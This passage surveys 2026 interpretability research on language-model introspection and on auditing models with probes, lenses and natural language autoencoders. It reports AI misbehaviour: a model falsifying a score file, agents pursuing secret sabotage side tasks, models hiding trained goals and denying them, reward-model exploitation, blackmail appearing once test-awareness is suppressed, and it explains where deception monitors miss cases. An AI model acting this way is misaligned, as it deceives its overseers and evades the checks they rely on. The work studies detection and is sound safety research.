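Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced this step in Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of the model's 62 layers. The model detected 38% of the injections and gave no false alarms, but the detection rate ranged from 0% for "silk" to 100% for "garlic".

Perhaps the detected vectors just happen to point in a direction that promotes "yes". In that case detection would depend on a score w · v exceeding some positive threshold, where v is the injected vector. For the difference between two concepts, A and B,

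w · (A − B) = −w · (B − A),

so at most one of the two opposite vectors could exceed the threshold. Among pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected both in 23.3% of cases, so a single direction can't be the whole explanation.

To find the layers involved, the researchers replaced the output of each later block with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the feed-forward block in layer 45 had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. They then used transcoders to split the feed-forward computation into features and scored each one by its direct contribution to the logit of "Yes" minus that of "No". The gate features are the 200 whose scores most strongly favour "No", and they lie in layers 45 to 61. In ordinary text, the highest-ranked one responds just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no". In the experiment, it is most active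 without an injection and weakens as the injected vector gets stronger in either direction.

A much larger set of features in earlier layers, most of them just after the injection, lowers the gates' activation. Macar and colleagues call these features evidence carriers. The injected vector activates many of them, and they become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some relate to the concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to interjections and informal transitions. Without the gates' support for "no", the model can answer "yes".

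The researchers tested both groups of features by resetting them to their values from a run without an injection, and by copying their values from a run with an injection into one without.

| Intervention | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Reset up to 200 gates during an injection | Falls from 39.5% to 10.1% |
| Reset 441,000 carriers during an injection | Falls from 38.6% to 13.8% |
| Copy the gates' values into a run without an injection | Rises to at most 25.1% |
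| Copy the carriers' values into a run without an injection | Rises to about 10.5% |

Resetting the gates switches them back on, so detection falls. Changing the 200 features that most favour "Yes" had almost no effect. Detection therefore seems to depend on turning off the default "no" rather than on separately promoting "yes".

Resetting the carriers for the top gate also roughly doubled the gate's activation. This is partly expected, because the researchers chose those carriers for their effect on the gate. But it also happened with "monuments", a concept the model never detected. The carriers evidently suppress the gate in that case too, but too little to change the answer.

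### Why no single carrier is necessary

A large group of carriers can change the answer even when no single carrier does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "No" leads "Yes" by 4 logits without an injection. An injection activates 1,000 carriers, each of which weakens the gates enough to reduce that lead by 0.006. Together they reduce it by 6, so "Yes" now leads by 2. Resetting one carrier only lowers the lead of "Yes" to 1.994, but resetting 334 restores the answer "No". Resetting one has little effect because each carrier contributes so little, whereas in self-repair other components make up for the loss.

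A method that tests components one at a time and keeps those with large effects would find the gates in this example and discard every carrier. The researcher might then conclude that detection happens in the late layers, although the gates only respond to evidence from earlier layers. Finding the carriers requires changing many features together.

Attention heads may contribute to detection as a group. Macar and colleagues examined 50 heads individually and found none that made detection noticeably easier to predict, and disabling any one attention layer had little effect. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, instead searched for sets of 32 heads that worked together across several middle layers. Their models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, saw ten labelled words and had to say which one the researchers had altered internally,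 or answer "none". Copying the selected heads' outputs from a run with an alteration into a run without one made the models report an alteration more often, and copying in the other direction made them answer "none" more often.

One or two attention heads in a later layer largely determined which word the model named, and testing heads individually was enough to find them. When a test combined these heads' outputs from an injection at one word with the other 32 heads' outputs from an injection at another, the models named the first word on 38% to 40% of trials and the second on 3% to 5%. So ranking heads one at a time can work for one step of a mechanism and fail for another. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because locating a change requires moving information between positions, which only attention can do.

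### What post-training adds

The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on about 40% of trials whether or not there was one, so a "yes" from it was not evidence of an injection. The post-trained version says "no" by default, which makes its answers informative.

Macar and colleagues tested successive checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B to find which training stage enables the model to detect an internal change. After SFT, the detection rate was 11.5 percentage points lower than the false-alarm rate. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, it was 9.8 points higher. The researchers then trained the SFT checkpoint on 5,000 pairs of answers. DPO raised the difference to +14.4 points, while training the model to imitate only the better answers left it at −13.5, and DPO with better and worse answers randomly swapped gave +0.6. No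 particular subject in the training data was necessary, so the comparison between answers seems to matter more than what they are about.

In the base version of Gemma, the top gate responded much less distinctly to injections, and no single layer stood out when the researchers exchanged layer outputs. They conclude that post-training develops the gates rather than merely activating existing ones. This is plausible but not certain, because they used transcoders trained on the post-trained model, which might miss a base-model gate that takes a different form. The layer exchanges are also uninformative in a model that answers the same way with and without an injection.

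But not every kind of self-report requires post-training. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's internal representation of one of nine sentences and asked the model which one had been changed. With a strong injection at the first layer, the base model chose correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. With an injection at layer 6, its accuracy was only 37.7%. One way to reconcile this with the Gemma result is that a base model can use the trace of an injection to choose between sentences, but has no stable default answer of "no" for the trace to change.

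A linear probe could identify the altered sentence long before the model could report it. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, a probe at layer 24 was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance. Even in the untrained model, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. An injection leaves a trace in almost any transformer, but the model has to learn separately to report it.

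### Reports that disappear in the final layers

A post-trained model may also represent "yes" internally but answer "no". Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (*Latent Introspection*, 2026) injected concept vectors into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an earlier exchange, and removed them before asking about the injection. The model could therefore detect the injection only through the stored states from that exchange. By default, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%.

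The logit lens, by contrast, showed a signal for "yes" emerging around layer 48 of 64, well after the injected layers. The signal was strongest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100%, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Adding a document to the prompt that explained how a model could access its earlier states raised the final probability of "yes" to 39.9% with an injection, but to only 0.8% without one.

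Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three explanations for the late drop but don't test them. Post-training may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities. Pretraining may already make such claims unlikely, for instance because they seldom appear in the training text. Or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to a cautious "no".

The Gemma results favour the first explanation. When Macar and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Gemma, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The top gate responded as usual, so refusal training seems to hold back reports by some other route. Adding a single trained vector at layer 29 raised detection on new concepts by 75 percentage points, with no false alarms. Much of the information needed for a correct report was therefore present but unused.

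Nobody has tested whether gates like Gemma's cause the late drop in Qwen. Gemma's gates begin about 73% of the way through the network. Qwen's "yes" signal doesn't appear until about that depth, so similar gates in Qwen would have to act mostly in the last few layers.

A lens can favour "yes" for reasons unrelated to the question, so the signal needs a control. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) provides one for two larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When the models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, and it fell in the late layers. On the control questions, which were ordinary questions whose answer was "no", injections lowered the ratio.

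### Introspection or a sense of disturbance?

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. This bias fully explained the apparent detection in the small open models studied in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026). Lindsey found no such bias when he asked Claude unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3-235B whether it had received an injection and whether another model had. At many layers, it said "yes" equally often to both questions. At others, it said "yes" more often about itself, but it also sometimes claimed to feel as if it had hands. A bias toward "yes" can't explain how models identify the altered word or sentence.

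A harder objection to answer is that models detect only that something is odd. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without directly changing its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had passed the usual test, but they often classified these trials as injections. When given "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injection. Singh and colleagues point out that a model could pass the usual test by following a simple rule, such as reporting an injection whenever an activation is unusually large, without representing its own states as such.

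Vector length alone doesn't explain the results. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model, and Zou and colleagues' models located them less often than chance. Still, the mechanism in Gemma fits a general detector of disturbances well, because many different carriers converge on the same gates. Resetting the gates also affected detection more than naming. When the researchers began the model's answer with "yes", so that it only had to name the concept, resetting the gates lowered its success rate from 57.7% to 46.2%. Lederman and Mahowald also found that models often detect a change without identifying it. When Qwen3-235B named a wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time.

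Zou and colleagues reply that detecting a disturbance counts as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and isn't a direct translation of it into words. This is partly a dispute about the word "introspection". The practical limit for honesty is that a model that can report a disturbance may be unable to say what caused it. In one test, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model did identify several of nine injected concepts from a shuffled list, but never "cats" or "bread".

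The detailed account of carriers and gates also rests mainly on one model, because few others have suitable transcoders, and it relies on another language model to judge the answers. Zou and colleagues tested three model families without using a language model as judge. They found a similar separation between detecting whether an internal change was made and identifying where, but in attention heads and on a different task.

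### Self-reports without an injection

Lindsey acknowledges that it is unclear how his results carry over to natural conditions, where users do not add vectors to a model's activations. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied a more natural case, in which models report preferences they acquired through fine-tuning. They used LoRA to train Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with randomly generated preferences that the training data never stated. They then asked the model how much weight each character gave to attributes such as noise and price.

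After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its descriptions correlated at only about 0.25 with its own choices. By step 3,000 these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to describe preferences. Removing the adapter layer by layer showed that the information had moved five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model can describe a preference only if it is stored early enough for existing reporting mechanisms to use it.

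Training all the layers of a 40-layer model had failed to teach it to report accurately on itself, but training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its self-reports markedly more accurate. Two fine-tuned models can therefore behave nearly the same way while only one can describe that behaviour, depending on how deep in the network training stores the preference.

In a further comparison of 32 pairs of models, the parts of the adapter that mattered for choosing and for reporting were more alike in the accurate reporters than in the inaccurate ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.34 against 0.08. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. All the accurate reporters started from the later checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier checkpoint, so some of the difference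 could come from the amount of earlier training.

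## What an audit must trace, and when one site is enough

If a model can't reliably describe what it has learned, an auditor has to inspect its internal states. How much of the network the auditor must inspect depends on the purpose of the audit. One well-chosen site may be enough to flag a known behaviour while it happens. Finding an unknown behaviour is harder, because the auditor doesn't know which site to choose. Explaining what causes a behaviour usually means following information across layers and positions. No current method can certify that a behaviour is absent, even if it reads every layer.

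### Flagging a behaviour while it happens

A monitor needs a signal that reliably accompanies the behaviour, whether or not the model acts on it. A linear probe can provide one with little extra compute, because the model already computes the vectors and the probe only adds a weighted sum. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to earn reward, and describes probes that detect it in real time.

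For deception, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training set of 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a statement the model should know is false. In a typical example, the assistant gives a wrong answer and then says "Yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately. The researchers trained probes on these conversations and used the probes to monitor AI agents, some of which had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task.

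After each of the agent's actions, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the agent's reply as "No" and then as "Yes", and subtracted the probe's score for "Yes" from its score for "No". If the agent is working on the side task, "No" is the lie and should get the higher score. The subtraction cancels anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally.

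On SHADE-Arena, a set of such sabotage scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%. The best language model that read only the agent's actions had 97.7% and was far more expensive to run. The difference was larger when both detectors were set to flag only 1% of harmless steps. At that threshold, a probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught at least 25 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor using the open model Kimi K3. Commercial monitors did worse than the best open ones because their providers blocked many requests, so the results don't show how well they would do otherwise.

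The researchers also set each threshold on the test data, but a company would have to set it in advance. Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for an agent that takes many steps. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A probe may therefore be most useful for choosing which steps to check with a monitor that needs more compute.

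The probes also detected lies that a reader couldn't recognise from the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a different hidden goal and deny it, so the same denial could be a lie from one version and true from another. For five versions, the probe separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC between 90.4% and 99.7%. Probes had been ineffective on seven of these models in a 2026 study by Cooney and colleagues, so a probe's training data and design evidently matter a great deal.

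But a simpler method did about as well on the hidden goals. Asking each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the output probabilities of "No" and "Yes" gave a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe. In this test, an auditor who could see the output probabilities would have gained little from looking inside the network.

### One layer or several

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tried layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, then focused on layer 20 alone. The researchers trained probes on simple true and false statements and tested them on ten datasets with different kinds of deception. No single probe was best on all ten datasets.

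An auditor might therefore need several probes at the same layer rather than probes at several layers. But the paper's comparison probably overstates the gain from choosing among probes, because it reports the best probe for each dataset, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which kind of deception to expect.

Combining layers could help if different kinds of lie are easiest to detect at different layers. Suppose one kind has a d′ of 2 at layer 15 and 0 at layer 30, and another kind has the reverse. A probe at either layer misses one kind completely. If the noise at the two layers is independent and equally large, averaging the two scores halves the signal but divides the noise by only √2. The average therefore has a d′ of about 1.4 for both kinds, which is lower than the 2 at the better layer but higher than the 0 at the other.

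Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes that combine layers in different ways. The simplest design averages the scores of separate linear probes trained at up to six layers, and uses only one token near the end. Two more complex designs combine information across the layers before scoring, and use all the tokens of the last exchange. In SHADE-Arena, all the designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another on most of the larger models. But on Kimi K3, the complex designs reached 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the averaged linear probes and 0.94 for averaged nonlinear ones. The complex designs also did consistently better when a hint in the prompt had led the model to give an answer it didn't believe.

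This is some evidence for combining layers, but the complex probes also read more tokens, and even the simple design uses several layers. A cleaner test would change only the number of layers and keep the token, training data and type of probe fixed. CLAP, a 2025 design by Suresh and colleagues that combines layers at a single position, would be a good starting point.

A probe can also detect a concept that the model's answer does not reflect. In a monitor, this mostly causes false alarms. For example, a probe for harmful content might flag a request that the model internally represents as harmful and then refuses. The follow-up question in *Telling FIBS* reduces this problem because it concerns what the model has done rather than the topic of the conversation.

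### Finding a behaviour nobody has specified

Training a probe requires examples of the behaviour, so an auditor with only a vague suspicion needs a tool that works without them, such as the Jacobian lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports tests of the lens on two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One exploited flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and the lens's readings of it contained "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and its readings contained "secretly" and "trick".

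A lens always returns some words, so a suspicious reading means little without a comparison. The earlier tests on a model that had learned to cheat at programming used a clean checkpoint for this. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) adds that a model trained to sabotage code can give suspicious readings even when its code looks unremarkable, so an auditor wouldn't have to observe it sabotaging code.

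Researchers also used the lens on a transcript from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had edited the file that recorded a system's score instead of improving the system's performance. While it was writing the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the lens readings. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of intent. The reading does suggest intent, but the word could also describe what the model was doing to the data.

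An improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations and fits a separate Jacobian to each group, then mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that it shows intermediate reasoning steps more reliably than the original, though they present the result as preliminary.

#### Descriptions instead of word lists

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's internal vector in whole sentences instead of a list of words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a single vector in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second copy keeps only the layers up to the one the vector came from, and tries to reconstruct the vector from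 the description alone.

The researchers trained both copies to reduce the reconstruction error. They measured success by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h is the original vector, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average of all the vectors. Always guessing the average vector gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

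This formula doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable. They stay readable because the researchers first trained the two copies on ordinary summaries. The descriptions often contain false details, such as a quotation that isn't in the text, although the general theme is usually right. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

Despite these errors, the descriptions gave the researchers a useful lead during the Opus 4.6 audit. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The NLA suggested that the model had identified the user as a native Russian speaker long before it began to answer, so the researchers searched the training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

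Another test of NLAs used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Its developers trained it on invented documents about 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models.

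Agents with an NLA succeeded even without access to the training data. Earlier tools had not reliably allowed this, and sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The NLA didn't help agents find significantly more individual habits, but it did help them connect a habit to the motive behind it. When an agent could search the pretraining documents, it often found the invented ones almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help further.

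The result depended on the layer. An NLA trained just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models. One trained two thirds of the way through mentioned individual preferences but not the idea that connected them. One site was enough in this test only because previous work had already found a feature for reward-model bias at the earlier layer, which is why the researchers chose it.

The descriptions may also include information that didn't come from that layer, because the copy that writes them started with the audited model's weights, which had already been trained on the invented documents. This matters little for finding a hidden motive, but it makes NLAs weaker evidence about where the model represents that motive.

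Reading many layers this way would take a lot of compute. For one layer of Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, and each reading produces about 500 tokens.

An auditor who has the base model can instead compare it directly with the fine-tuned model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. The method can find a behaviour from the weights, so an auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger first.

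### Explaining the cause

A reading from one position can suggest the wrong explanation. In another case from the Opus 4.6 audit, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. At the token where it gave the answer, the NLA's description referred to deception.

The descriptions at earlier tokens contained no such references. They suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and later retrieved that result. An attribution graph supported this account, showing that the final answer drew on both the model's own result and the tool's, with more attention to the model's own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive, though someone who read only the answer token might have concluded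 that it had planned to.

After tracing a cause, an audit doesn't always need to monitor the whole path. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a known mechanism can predict when a model will fail on unfamiliar inputs. In one task, the model must judge whether an item's price lies between two limits. The researchers first found the directions that carry an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. They then changed an irrelevant detail, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign.

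To predict whether an answer to a changed prompt is correct, they copy only the intermediate result from that prompt into a run that the model is known to handle correctly:

r = (I − QᵀQ) · r(known) + QᵀQ · r(new).

The rows of Q are the directions that carry the result, so QᵀQ selects that part of the vector and I − QᵀQ selects the rest. If the combined run gives the same answer the model gave to the new prompt, the model probably used its usual method, and the answer is probably correct. The researchers repeat this with several known runs and average the results.

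Across five tasks, this improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods, which included the model's own confidence and ordinary probes. The gain came mainly on unfamiliar inputs. A small set of directions at one site can therefore support good predictions if researchers have shown that the model uses them. The method needs a known mechanism and a task with a definite right answer, and so far few honesty problems have either.

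Interest in explaining particular incidents has grown. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes how Anthropic's team moved from trying to understand models completely to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. The team now focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that models don't mention in their reasoning and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models do more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

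Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues said they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results.

### Why locating a behaviour need not show where to edit it

The place where an audit locates a behaviour may not be the best place to repair it. In 2022, researchers used a form of activation patching to locate factual recall in the middle feed-forward layers of GPT models, then changed individual facts by editing weights there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested the connection between locating and editing in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They found that the layers where patching located a fact were often not the layers where editing it worked best, and that patching results added almost nothing to predictions of whether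 an edit would succeed.

Patching identifies the states that carry the old answer, while an edit only has to produce a new one. Suppose layer 10 supplies the information that Bokaro is in India, which puts "India" 4 logits above "China". An edit at layer 20 that lowers "India" by 6 logits whenever the prompt asks for Bokaro's country will change the answer to "China", even though layer 20 never held the fact.

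The reverse inference fails for the same reason. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch found that well-optimised edits at randomly chosen attention heads could change a model's truthfulness about as much as edits at heads selected by a localisation method.

Where the edit is made still affects what else it changes. If the model computes Bokaro's currency from "India" before layer 20, the edited model will output that Bokaro is in China and that its shops take rupees. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues tested edits by rephrasing the question and trying to retrain the fact. They reported that edits to the components that look up a fact held up better than edits to components chosen mainly by their effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that most methods they tested for removing hazardous knowledge appeared to hide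 it instead.

Localisation can also help with temporary changes to a model's internal states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the NLA's description of a planned rhyme and turned the edited description back into a vector. In Claude Opus 4.6, substituting this vector for the original had no effect on the rhyme, and adding the difference between the edited and unedited versions worked only about half the time. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, making the substitution at the layer where earlier work had located the planning consistently produced "mouse". The models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the right layer made the difference.

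### Certifying that a behaviour is absent

Failing to find a behaviour is much weaker evidence than finding it. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda's view that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little."

In *Telling FIBS*, for example, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With free-tier customers, it behaved like the original model. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest answers, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers, but only 2% of the denials when free-tier customers asked about the same goal.

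The researchers suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal when it talks to free-tier users. If so, a probe at another layer wouldn't help, because there would be nothing to detect in those conversations. Comparing the weights with those of the original model might still reveal what fine-tuning changed.

Testing many conversations helps only if some of them trigger the behaviour. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 1,000 test conversations and a probe detects 94% of those cases. The chance that the probe never detects it in n conversations is (1 − 0.00094)ⁿ, which falls below 5% after about 3,200 conversations.

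A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. In a scenario that gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a chance to blackmail an executive, the model never blackmails him, but the Jacobian lens shows "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When Anthropic's researchers removed the directions for such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Removing directions can also disturb a model in other ways, but the result makes it hard to treat the original good behaviour as proof that the model is safe.

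NLAs found signs of test awareness in more than 5% of Opus 4.6's responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. The rate in ordinary coding conversations was 4%, and both flagged conversations were about designing evaluations.

On the blackmail evaluation, however, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model openly stated it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read only 50 random tokens from each response, which could be several thousand tokens long, and often missed the part where the model said it was being tested. Even the descriptions at tokens next to that statement didn't show awareness. Awareness can therefore be missing from the sampled tokens but clear elsewhere in the same response.

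### A worked audit

Suppose a fine-tuned model answers "False" to "Is this statement true? The city of Bokaro is in India. Answer:". It does the same for a hundred other Indian cities, and answers "True" when a statement says they are in China. The base model gets all of these right. For the Bokaro prompt, the score of "True" minus the score of "False" is +3 in the base model and −3 in the fine-tuned one. A probe in a middle layer of the fine-tuned model still classifies the statement as true.

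#### What the probe can establish

The auditor first has to use negated statements, such as "Bokaro is not in China", to check that the probe detects truth and not just whether the city and country belong together.

If the probe passes, the auditor can compare token positions. If a probe trained on the base model works at "India" in both models but fails at the last position in the fine-tuned one, fine-tuning has probably changed how the model uses the fact. If that probe fails at "India" but a newly trained one works there, fine-tuning has kept the information but changed its form.

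This may be enough to flag further denials. The auditor can measure how often the probe classifies an ordinary statement as true while the model answers "False", then set an alarm for that mismatch. Even this simple monitor compares two sites, the middle layer and the output.

#### What the lens adds

Next, the auditor reads the last position at each layer. If "True" leads in the middle layers and "False" only near the end, the false answer probably takes over late. If "False" already leads in the middle, the change takes effect earlier. Words such as "pretend" or "secretly" would suggest deliberate deception, which the auditor could test with other prompts. The absence of such words tells the auditor little, because the information may be present in a form the lens doesn't show.

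Reading the same vectors with both the base model's lens and the fine-tuned model's lens could also reveal a change in the later layers.

#### What patching by position adds

The auditor then copies the base model's states into the fine-tuned model, first at the statement's positions and then, in a separate run, at the positions after it. Suppose that copying the statement's states raises the score difference only from −3 to −2.4 at every depth, while copying the later positions at layer 16 raises it to +2.4. The shares of the repair are

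(−2.4 + 3) / 6 = 0.1 and (2.4 + 3) / 6 = 0.9.

The fine-tuned model's representation of the statement is then mostly usable, and the problem arises when later positions process it. If copying the statement's states had instead raised the difference to +2, or 83% of the repair, that would have meant fine-tuning had changed the representation itself. The probe could still have succeeded, because it measures only one direction.

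If neither copy helps much alone but copying both restores the right answer, both changes must be reversed. If either copy is enough, either place can supply the correct information on its own. The auditor should also copy the fine-tuned states into the base model to see whether they are enough to cause the denial.

#### What the four-cell comparison adds

Finally, the auditor cuts both models at layer 16, swaps their upper layers to make two hybrids, and runs all four models. If the denial appears whenever the lower layers come from the fine-tuned model, the cause lies below the cut, and retraining the upper layers might hide the denial without removing its cause. If the denial instead appears whenever the upper layers come from the fine-tuned model, restoring the base model's upper layers should repair the answer.

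If only the fully fine-tuned model denies the fact, the denial needs both fine-tuned halves, so restoring either one would stop it. If both hybrids deny the fact, either fine-tuned half is enough to cause the denial, and a repair has to change both. The result can depend on where the model is split, so the auditor should repeat the comparison at several depths.

#### Where the audit needs a base model

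| Step | With the base model | With only the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Shows whether training changed the form of the information | Shows whether the information is decodable now |
| Lens | Separates a changed vector from changed later layers | Shows which words the vector favours in the current model |
| Patching | Shows which states carry the effect of fine-tuning | Shows which states distinguish two prompts in the current model |
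| Four-cell comparison | Shows whether changes above and below the cut depend on each other | Not possible |

A checkpoint saved just before the suspected training stage is often a better comparison model than the pretrained one, because the comparison then excludes the effects of earlier stages. An auditor with only the fine-tuned model can still patch states between two prompts, for example one that leads the model to deny the fact and one that leads it to answer correctly. This can show how the model produces the denial, but not whether fine-tuning created that mechanism or the base model already had it.
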